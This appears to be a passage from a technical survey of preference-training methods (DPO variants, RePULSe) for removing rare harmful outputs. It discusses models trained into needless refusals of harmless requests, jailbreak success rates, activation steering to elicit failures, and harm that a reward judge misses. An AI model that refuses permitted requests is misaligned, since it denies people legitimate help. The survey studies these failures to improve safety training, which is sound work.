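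The discarded pairs may be valuable in other datasets. Lu, Zhu and Yu improved mathematical reasoning using near misses that were similar to correct solutions by design, so a CHES filter might remove many of them. Because CHES measures similarity, it cannot distinguish pairs in which the rejected response contains a real error from pairs of refusals in which the preference was often only a tie-break. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering helps with general instruction following.

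The test counted only refusals of unsafe requests, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore cannot show whether filtering or the supervised term also made the models refuse harmless requests.

### The squeezing effect

Good responses can also lose probability when the loss has no chosen response. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls one form of this the *squeezing effect* and attributes it to improperly applied gradient ascent. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves probability mainly to the most likely response, and the other responses lose probability.

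The four-response example shows how large the effect can be. The table compares a push of size 1 on A, the most likely response, with pushes of the same size on D, the least likely.

| | A (good) | B (acceptable) | C (bad) | D (dangerous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| After one push on A | 88.1% | 11.8% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| After one push on D | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.04% | 0.002% |
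| After five pushes on D | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0009% | 0.0000006% |

The first penalty on D lowers its probability by less than 0.01 percentage points, but A's probability rises by 5.3 points, more than 600 times as much. Nearly all of A's gain comes from B. After five penalties on D, B's probability has fallen by a factor of 94, although no step penalised B.

The push on A is weak because, under the softmax rule, it lowers A's logit by only 1 − p(A), or 0.1. The push on D is almost full strength, and it raises A's logit nine times as much as B's. This continues however rare D becomes, so late pushes barely lower D's probability but still lower B's.

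DPO offers some protection. When both responses are single tokens, raising the chosen response cancels these side effects. In longer responses, the cancellation stops where the two texts diverge. Suppose again that A begins with "I", while C and D begin with "Sure". For the pair (A, C), the side effects cancel at the first word. After "Sure", DPO lowers the probability of the rest of C without raising a chosen response there, so the rest of D becomes more likely to follow "Sure".

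DPO's push also fades as the pair becomes well separated. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that it fades too late. Their remedy is to multiply the rejected response's term in the DPO margin by a *cooling weight*:

weight = σ((average log-probability per token − floor)/τ)

The developer sets the floor, below which a response counts as already unlikely, and τ, which controls how gradually the weight changes. On COCO, a standard image-captioning test, a 72-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text scored 136.9 after ordinary DPO and 142.6 with this method. On MMMU, a set of questions about images, it scored 71.1% after DPO and 74.6% with this method. These scores are averages over five runs.

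Their method also adds a penalty to the supervised training before DPO, and this penalty applies to bad responses only while they are fairly likely. Their paper describes the penalty as keeping bad responses from becoming too unlikely, but the formula does the reverse. The overall gain therefore comes from both changes, though by their account mostly from the cooling weight.

A cooling weight removes the push from unlikely responses, but it can still act against rare failures because it uses the average log-probability per token. Making a 100-token response 1,000 times rarer lowers that average by only 0.07, so a fluent harmful answer can keep a high weight long after it has become rare. The weight mainly drops for responses full of tokens that the policy would hardly ever choose, which a developer has little reason to penalise. With one-token responses, there is no difference between a rare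 response and one made of unlikely tokens, so the weight would protect D.

### Losses that push less on the rejected response

DPO-Shift, Bounded-DPO and adding a supervised term all make the push on the rejected response weaker than the push on the chosen one. They differ in how much they weaken it and in whether it weakens further as the rejected response becomes rare. The table gives the push on the rejected response as a share of the push on the chosen one, with β = 0.1.

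| Loss | At the start | After the rejected response becomes ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Bounded-DPO | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| DPO with a supervised term of weight 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The last row shows the main problem with a supervised term. Cho, Oh and colleagues (*Rethinking DPO*, 2025) point out that at these common settings the term is at least ten times as strong as DPO's push on the chosen response, and that it never weakens. They trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. With the supervised term, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100% and the model moved far from the reference. In their analysis of the loss for one pair, weights of 0.1 or less barely changed DPO's behaviour, and a weight of 10 was far too strong.

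DPO-Shift, from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiplies the rejected response's term in the margin by a factor g, slightly below 1. The resulting update combines two familiar ones:

∇ log p(y_w) − g · ∇ log p(y_l) = g · [∇ log p(y_w) − ∇ log p(y_l)] + (1 − g) · ∇ log p(y_w)

The first part is DPO and the second is a small supervised term. Unlike the usual supervised term, this one shrinks along with DPO's gradient as the preferred and rejected responses become well separated.

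Even a small change in g can matter because chosen and rejected responses have much in common. Under DPO, the increase and decrease in the probability of their shared grammar and style cancel. Setting g below 1 makes these shared features slightly more likely, and setting it above 1 makes them less likely. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with g = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text. With g = 0.95, the model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. This means the typical probability of each token was about 1 in 4.5 instead of 1 in 19.

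However, the model separates chosen from rejected responses less well as g falls. Yang and colleagues tested 16 settings, some of which changed g during training, on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scores answers out of 10. Seven settings beat DPO with Llama-3-8B, but only three did with Qwen 2-7B. The lowest value of g, 0.5, was clearly worse with both models. DPO-Shift won more convincingly when a judge compared its answers with DPO's, but the judge took into account how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method designed to keep such answers likely. The evidence that DPO-Shift prevents displacement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it gives better answers.

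Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability p(y_l) in the loss with a mixture of p(y_l) and p_ref(y_l). An equal mixture worked best. This mixture cannot drop below half of p_ref(y_l), however unlikely the rejected response becomes. Near that limit, the loss can fall much further only if the chosen response becomes more likely.

The same fact guarantees that the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability, as long as the loss never rises. The ratio of p(y_w) to the mixture can't fall below its starting value of p_ref(y_w)/p_ref(y_l). Since the mixture is at least half of p_ref(y_l), p(y_w) must be at least half of p_ref(y_w). Cho and colleagues prove this for a dataset with one pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the guarantee does not cover each pair.

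On IFEval, a test of 541 instructions whose results a program can check, Bounded-DPO had the best scores:

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 |

It also scored highest on GSM8K's mathematics problems, at 30.0% compared with 27.5% for DPO. But each figure comes from a single training run, and a score on 541 instructions has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The individual gains could therefore be due to chance, although the consistent ordering is encouraging.

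Bounded-DPO is slow to remove rare failures. Its push on the rejected response shrinks in proportion to that response's probability, as NPO's does at β = 1, so each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many steps as the last. Cho and colleagues present this as a fix for DPO's gradient, which they say grows without limit as p(y_l) approaches zero. Only the derivative with respect to the probability itself grows this way. In the gradient with respect to the logits, the softmax cancels the growth, so DPO's push stays bounded.

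Bounded-DPO can also suppress good responses outside the dataset. With a single pair, its loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 1. For the pair (A, D), training to that optimum would remove the acceptable B along with the dangerous D. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, the model stayed close to the reference, so ordinary training may stop well short of this optimum.

### When RePULSe runs out of failures

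RePULSe can suppress good responses for a different reason. The reward-weighted target always sums to one, so once training has removed every failure, all of the target's probability goes to acceptable responses. Suppose C and D are gone, leaving A with a probability of about 90% and B with about 10%. At λ = 2, B makes up 86% of the target and A 14%. The total penalty is as strong as when the target was almost entirely D, but most of it now falls on B, an acceptable answer.

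With the threshold target, a trainer can skip the penalty for a prompt if no sample scores below the threshold. Training on the worst fraction of responses falls in between. With a fraction of 1%, the worst responses are now all B, but the CVaR update pushes a response down only in proportion to how far it scores below the cutoff. While B's probability is above 1%, the cutoff is B's own reward, so the update does not push B down. Once B's probability drops below 1%, the cutoff rises to A's reward and training starts to penalise B.

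How much of B's probability remains depends on the penalty weight α. The table uses the earlier formula for RePULSe's optimum, with β = 1 and λ = 2. C and D have almost zero probability in every row except the first, which is ordinary RLHF.

| α | Final probability of B | Steps to make D ten times rarer, once only A and D remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | thousands or more |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 115 |
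| 0.03 | 0.4% | 38 |
| 0.1 | 0.007% | 12 |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, low values of α did little to reduce the failure rate, while high values lowered the average return too much. This is probably because real training stops before the optimum and relies on an imperfect sampler. If training could reach the optimum, the smallest α would be best, because it removes the failures and keeps most of B.

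However, average return is a poor way to detect this loss. At α = 0.1, RePULSe makes B about 200 times rarer than ordinary RLHF does, but the average return is only 0.014 lower because A is a better answer. A developer who wants to keep several acceptable ways of answering needs to measure diversity directly.

The sampler's responses to harmless prompts are mostly nonsense, but Zhao and colleagues publish at least one exception. When asked how to clear a drain with a plunger, the Llama sampler wrote a fairly ordinary step-by-step guide. The oddest detail was a caulk gun in the list of materials. When such a response gets most of the weight, RePULSe penalises all of it, including the useful parts. The trained policies still answered both of the harmless questions shown in the paper, which is reassuring, but two questions are far too few to estimate a refusal rate.

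One possible compromise is to train the sampler on the reward-weighted target, so that it always has something to learn from, but penalise only the samples that score below a failure threshold. This would stop the penalty on B without stopping the search for failures. Zhao and colleagues do not report testing this combination.

### What to monitor and what to change

A fall in the log-probability of chosen responses on held-out pairs is an early warning that training is suppressing good responses, and measuring it takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues track the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses throughout training to decide when to stop. Cho and colleagues also track the combined probability of the two responses in a pair. If that falls, the model is moving towards responses that are not in the dataset.

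A fall in the probability of chosen responses is a reason to investigate, but not always a reason to stop training. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that such falls are often harmless in that setting. To check whether a fall is harmful, a developer can sample new responses to the prompts whose chosen responses lost the most probability, and read them.

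Refusal rates should be measured separately on harmful and harmless requests. The harmless set should include questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Neither Razin and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report a refusal rate on harmless requests. The tests used to evaluate DPO-Shift, Bounded-DPO and the cooling weight would reveal frequent refusals of ordinary questions, but they do not separately measure refusals of questions that merely sound dangerous.

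This measurement needs far fewer samples than measuring rare failures. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in needless refusals from 2% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,140 harmless prompts per model. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 20,000 takes about 470,000 samples per model.

To measure diversity, a developer can sample a fixed number of responses to each of several open-ended prompts and count how many are meaningfully different. In the squeezing example, 100 samples would contain about ten copies of B before training and probably none after five pushes on D. The average reward would have risen, so a developer who tracked only reward would see the change as an improvement.

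DPO at β = 0.1 can turn a twofold imbalance between chosen and rejected responses into a 1,000-fold one, so the dataset's composition is worth checking before training. If nearly every chosen response is a refusal, the model may refuse too often. Adding harmless prompts with helpful chosen responses should counteract this.

| Method | Main warning sign | Change to try first | Cost of the change |
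|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Chosen responses lose probability and new samples are worse | Drop pairs with no real difference, using labels or CHES | Less data, and possibly the loss of useful near misses |
| DPO, when the pairs are too valuable to drop | Same | DPO-Shift with a factor near 0.95, or Bounded-DPO | Weaker separation of good from bad, or slower removal of rare failures |
| RePULSe | Diversity or average return falls while few samples score below the failure threshold | Lower α, or penalise only samples below the threshold | Slower removal of failures; the threshold version is untested |
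| Reweighting the policy's own samples | Most of the penalised samples are acceptable | Replace the fixed fraction with a failure threshold | No penalty on prompts where sampling finds no failure |
| Penalising bad examples alone | Repetitive or garbled answers to ordinary prompts, as in the collapse under gradient ascent | A loss that fades, such as NPO, and ordinary training on good answers | Slower removal of failures, and the need for a set of good answers |

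## Finding the failures that training missed

A trained policy may still give a dangerous answer for several reasons. The preference pairs may not have contained the answer, and training on similar answers may not have generalised to it. The sampler may have failed to find it, the reward model may have scored it as acceptable, or the training prompts may never have led to it. Each cause needs a different remedy. Three measurements that take little compute help to tell the causes apart: the answer's reward, its probability under the sampler, and how far its log-probability moved during training.

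### Responses missing from the preference pairs

Pan and colleagues prove that if a response appears in no pair for a prompt, a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged. They use this to argue that the data must include enough excellent answers, since training cannot promote one that is missing. But the proof doesn't depend on the quality of the response, so the theorem applies equally to bad responses. Kim and colleagues prove the same result and conclude that a policy that performs poorly outside the data will continue to do so.

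Pan and colleagues' proof works with each response's log-ratio, log(p(y)/p_ref(y)), and simplifies in three ways. It assumes training can change each log-ratio independently, drops terms proportional to the square of the learning rate, and does not require the probabilities to sum to one. Dropping the squared terms is harmless at typical learning rates of about 0.00001, but the other two simplifications matter.

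In the four-response example, the earlier DPO step on the pair (A, C) left D's logit unchanged but lowered its probability by 4.4%, because the probabilities must sum to one. B's probability also fell by 4.4%, so B remained 989 times as likely as D. For a policy with a separate logit for each response, the accurate version of the theorem is that the ratios between the probabilities of responses outside the data stay the same.

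A smaller step would not remove the discrepancy. The change in log p(D) is approximately

size of the push × [p(rejected) − p(chosen)]

which here is 0.05 × (0.001 − 0.90), or −0.045. The sign depends on which response in the pair is more likely. If the developer preferred B to A, one step would make D 4% more likely and ten steps would make it 40% more likely. The increase would peak at about 67% and then reverse as B took over. When chosen responses come from a stronger model, the policy may well find them less likely than the rejected ones, and DPO can then begin by making missing failures slightly more common.

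KTO, NPO and any other loss applied to a fixed list of responses share this weakness. Methods that generate the responses they penalise can in principle avoid it.

DPO's training metrics do not reveal the problem. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with DPO. In one attempt, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly and reached a margin of 1.0, yet it refused none of 16 held-out requests. Its answers did not change even on prompts from the training data. Zero refusals in 16 requests is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 17%, but that is still far below the training accuracy.

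The margin compares two fixed texts, so it doesn't show what the model will write when a user prompts it. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1.0 means that the odds of the chosen text against the rejected one have risen about 22,000-fold. A refusal whose probability started at one in a trillion could still be at only one in 45 million, and the model has many ways of complying besides the rejected response in the dataset.

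A better test uses a small set of known failures that are not in the preference pairs, along with unrelated acceptable answers to the same prompts. The developer records the log-probability of each response before and after training, which takes one pass of the model per response. If the log-probabilities of both groups fall by about the same amount, the chosen responses have probably just taken a larger share of the probability, and training has not singled out the failures. The developer can then sample from the trained policy, pick out the failures and use them as rejected responses in another round of DPO.

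### When training on one response changes another

In a real network, training can reach responses outside the data through shared parameters. For a small step, penalising a response y changes the log-probability of another response y′ by about

−step size × [∇ log p(y) · ∇ log p(y′)]

If the dot product is positive, y′ becomes less likely along with y. If it is negative, penalising y makes y′ more likely.

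In Kim and colleagues' spillover experiment, which used 64 prompts, a training step on one pair of responses also raised the probability of a response similar to the chosen one. ChatGPT-4o wrote the chosen and rejected responses. The researchers added an unrelated answer and a light paraphrase of the chosen response, with changes such as synonyms and different punctuation, but they did not include a paraphrase of the rejected response. The formula suggests that the probability of a close copy of a rejected response would fall, just as the paraphrase's probability rose, but a close copy is the easiest case. A dangerous answer that shares only its topic with the rejected response may behave more like the unrelated answer, whose probability hardly changed.

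Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence about penalised responses. They found that a penalty threshold of −3 reduced the worst outputs more than a threshold of −5. The −3 threshold covers everything the −5 threshold does, plus some milder failures. If the penalty was the same size in both cases, penalising the milder failures must account for the improvement, most likely through shared parameters. Milder failures are also usually more common, so training can penalise them more often. However, Zhao and colleagues give no figures for this preliminary test, which used REINFORCE with a changed reward rather than RePULSe.

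How far DPO generalises also depends on how the developer presents the data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorts preference pairs by difficulty, then introduces harder pairs and updates the reference model as training progresses. This lowered the rate of harmful responses on unfamiliar kinds of prompt by 13.6 percentage points, averaged over three model families with three training runs each. The success rate of five jailbreak attacks fell by 16.5 points, and the models still refused almost no harmless requests.

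The order of the pairs may not explain the whole gain. Updating the reference model also restores DPO's gradient to full strength, so some of the improvement could come from stronger training. A developer could test this by shuffling the pairs while updating the reference model on the same schedule.

If known failures outside the training data are not becoming rarer, the first thing to try is a wider range of rejected responses, including milder failures and several wordings of each. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is a looser penalty threshold. Either change increases the risk of suppressing acceptable answers.

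### When the sampler stops finding failures

RePULSe's sampler drew only ten responses to each prompt over the whole training run in the SmolLM experiment, and eight in the Llama experiment. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 responses to a prompt, a copy of the policy has about a 0.1% chance of producing it in ten draws. The sampler must therefore learn mostly from other prompts. It can learn a general tendency, such as complying with harmful requests, but it will probably miss a failure specific to a few prompts.

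Zhao and colleagues suspect that strong KL penalties kept the responses in their experiments varied enough, and that exploration could be a bigger problem at larger scale. They leave methods for improving exploration to future work.

A failure-prone model like the one Angell and colleagues built for measurement could help find failures that training missed. They made theirs with *activation steering*, which needs no training. They took the difference between the model's average internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing. They could also let the steered copy write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest.

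Suppose the steered copy opens with "Sure" half the time. After "Sure", the policy produces D one time in eleven, so D appears in one draw out of 22 instead of one in 10,000. The importance weight is easy to calculate because the two models differ only on the first word. It is the policy's probability of opening with "Sure" divided by the steered copy's, 0.0011/0.5, or 0.0022. A developer could train RePULSe's sampler on a mixture of these draws and the sampler's own until the sampler finds failures unaided. Zhao and colleagues report no test of this.

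When few samples fall below the failure threshold, the sampler may have stopped exploring and be missing failures, or few failures may remain. These cases are hard to tell apart from the sampler's output alone. Zhao and colleagues observe that their sampler generally produces fewer bad responses as the policy learns to avoid them.

The same ambiguity arises when the sampler produces only one kind of failure. Near the end of the two-token experiment, it typically produced "member" or "contributor" followed by one mild vulgarity that was not on the list defining a failure. The sampler may have collapsed to a single kind of output, or the listed words may already have become so rare under the policy that the mild one dominated the target.

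Developers can use a bank of known failures to tell these explanations apart. For each failure, they calculate the importance weight that RePULSe would give it and compare this with the weights of the sampler's usual responses. In the earlier example of a sampler that almost always produces the insult, the dangerous instructions would have about a million times the insult's weight. A weight this large means that the policy can still produce the response, but the sampler produces it too rarely. If the weight is small, the failure now has little probability under the target, so the sampler should rarely produce it.

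To correct the neglect, a developer can add the missing failures to the sampler's training or run several samplers from different starting points.

A large λ narrows the range of failures that even a perfect sampler finds. At λ = 2, for example, D makes up 99.7% of the target. A sign of this problem is that the very worst scores disappear while responses just below the failure threshold remain as common as they would be after ordinary training.

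Lowering λ is the obvious remedy, but it shifts some of the penalty to acceptable answers. Another option is to raise every reward below some floor to that floor when calculating the target. With a floor of −4 and λ = 2, the target becomes 88% C, 9% D, 3% B and 0.5% A. Unlike the threshold target, this one still guides the sampler when no sample is bad enough to count as a failure, but the sampler no longer prioritises the most severe failures. Zhao and colleagues do not report trying this either.

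### Harmful answers that the reward model accepts

If the reward model gives D a score of +1 instead of −8, no rule based on that score will select D for a penalty. This affects RePULSe, CVaR training and DPO pairs that a reward model has ranked. Ordinary RLHF also loses most of its effect on D. If the reference model has the example's probabilities and β = 1, the best policy would give D a probability of about 4 in 100,000 instead of 5 in a billion. If the reward model scored D as an excellent answer, at +3, training would triple D's probability.

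A failure rate based on the same scores cannot show the problem, so the developer needs a second judge. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses two reference judges during reinforcement learning, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and gpt-oss-120b. They score the policy's training responses, but their scores never enter the reward. The paper tracks the *passed-harm rate*. Among responses to harmful prompts, this is the share that the reference judges rate as harmful but the judge supplying the reward rates as acceptable.

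The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In *concentration*, training removes the harm that the reward judge detects faster than the harm it misses, so the missed harm becomes a larger share of a shrinking total. In *escape*, the missed harm itself increases. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 responses to harmful prompts:

| | Before training | Concentration | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the reward judge rejects it | 90 | 12 | 5 |
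| Harmful, but the reward judge accepts it | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Share of harmful responses accepted | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Passed-harm rate | 1.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The policy in the last column gives more harmful responses than the policy in the middle column, and twice as many undetected ones as before training. A developer relying on the reward judge alone would still prefer it, because it has the fewest detected failures. The accepted share rises for both policies, so only the passed-harm rate distinguishes them.

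Qwen3Guard scores all 76,800 responses in each training run. The paper repeats the comparison under four definitions of harm: the first reference judge objects, the second objects, both object, or at least one objects. This helps avoid mistaking one judge's error for an escape. It cannot reveal harm that all the judges miss, which Angell and colleagues warn a capable misaligned model might produce.

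Human-labelled preference pairs can help here. If people rejected D in favour of A, DPO penalises D whatever the reward model's score. This advantage disappears when a reward model chooses the pairs, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments. People also overlook subtle errors. A developer who uses RePULSe can still benefit from human labels by scoring the labelled pairs with the reward model, reading those it ranks differently from the human labellers, and adding the pairs it got wrong to its training data. Raising α or using a better sampler would only strengthen the training against failures that the reward model already detects.

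### Prompts that training never used

RePULSe searches for bad responses to the prompts it is given, but it does not search for new prompts. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with automated red-teaming, in which a second model learns to write prompts that make the policy fail. DPO has the same limit, since every pair belongs to a prompt in the dataset. Both methods can improve behaviour on other prompts through generalisation, but neither looks for prompts on which the policy fails.

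Even a large prompt set has gaps. Zhao and colleagues combined harmful requests from the ALERT dataset with ordinary prompts from a public collection, then removed the longest prompts to save time and memory. Their training would therefore miss any unsafe behaviour that appears only after a long document or conversation.

A small change of wording can also raise the failure rate. Angell and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate was zero on a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 14% when the question asked for ways to "degrade" someone instead. The most dangerous wording can differ between models. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewording was the worst for both Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, but another was the worst for Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts found with another model are therefore a useful start, but a developer should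 also search with the policy itself.

A failure rate that is low on the training prompts but much higher on rewordings, real user queries or red-team prompts is a sign that training missed some prompts. The developer can then add the new prompts to training. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining red-teaming, which finds a prompt that sometimes produces a failure, with the sampler, which can find further failures for the same prompt. To measure whether the added training worked, the developer needs to keep some of the new prompts out of it.

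### Withholding one kind of failure

A developer can estimate how well training handles unknown failures by pretending not to know about one of them. The check has four steps:

1. Sort the known failures into kinds, such as insults, advice on fraud and unsafe medical advice.
2. Remove one kind from the training data, and add examples of other kinds so that the amount of data stays the same.
3. Train one model on the reduced data and another on the full data.
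4. Measure the withheld kind in both models and in the untrained one, using a judge that played no part in training.

Suppose the withheld failure occurs in 1% of responses before training, 0.01% after training on all the data, and 0.3% after training without examples of it. Training on all the data made the failure 100 times rarer, while generalisation alone made it only about three times rarer. Subtracting the rates would make generalisation look more effective, since it removed 0.7 of the 0.99 percentage points that the full data removed. The ratio is more informative for rare failures, because users will encounter the remaining 0.3%.

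The withheld kind of failure should be common enough to count. At a rate of 0.3%, 10,000 samples contain about 30 failures. The developer should repeat the check with different kinds, since training against insults may transfer easily to other insults but not to medical advice. Each check should also measure refusals of harmless requests.

*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) applied this kind of check to DPO, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the model's own jailbroken answers as the rejected responses. In one test, the training data left out every example about Native Americans, and the paper reports that the safety training still transferred strongly to that group. In another, the data left out logical rationalisation, the jailbreak strategy to which the model was most vulnerable. The share of these attacks that the model resisted still rose from 6% to 39%.

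The difference between the two tests makes sense, because changing the group named in a request leaves most of the prompt and answer the same, while a new jailbreak strategy changes how the whole request works. The second result does show generalisation, but 61% of attacks still succeeded. These failures were also very common, so the test provides little evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 responses.

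A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no equivalent test of RePULSe or of ordinary reinforcement learning. Such a test could keep the prompts for one kind of failure but remove those failures from DPO's pairs. This would test whether RePULSe's sampler can find failures that the dataset lacks, which is the main advantage Zhao and colleagues claim RePULSe has over DPO. For that comparison, RePULSe's reward model should not have been trained on examples of that kind of failure. Removing the prompts as well would test generalisation to new prompts instead.
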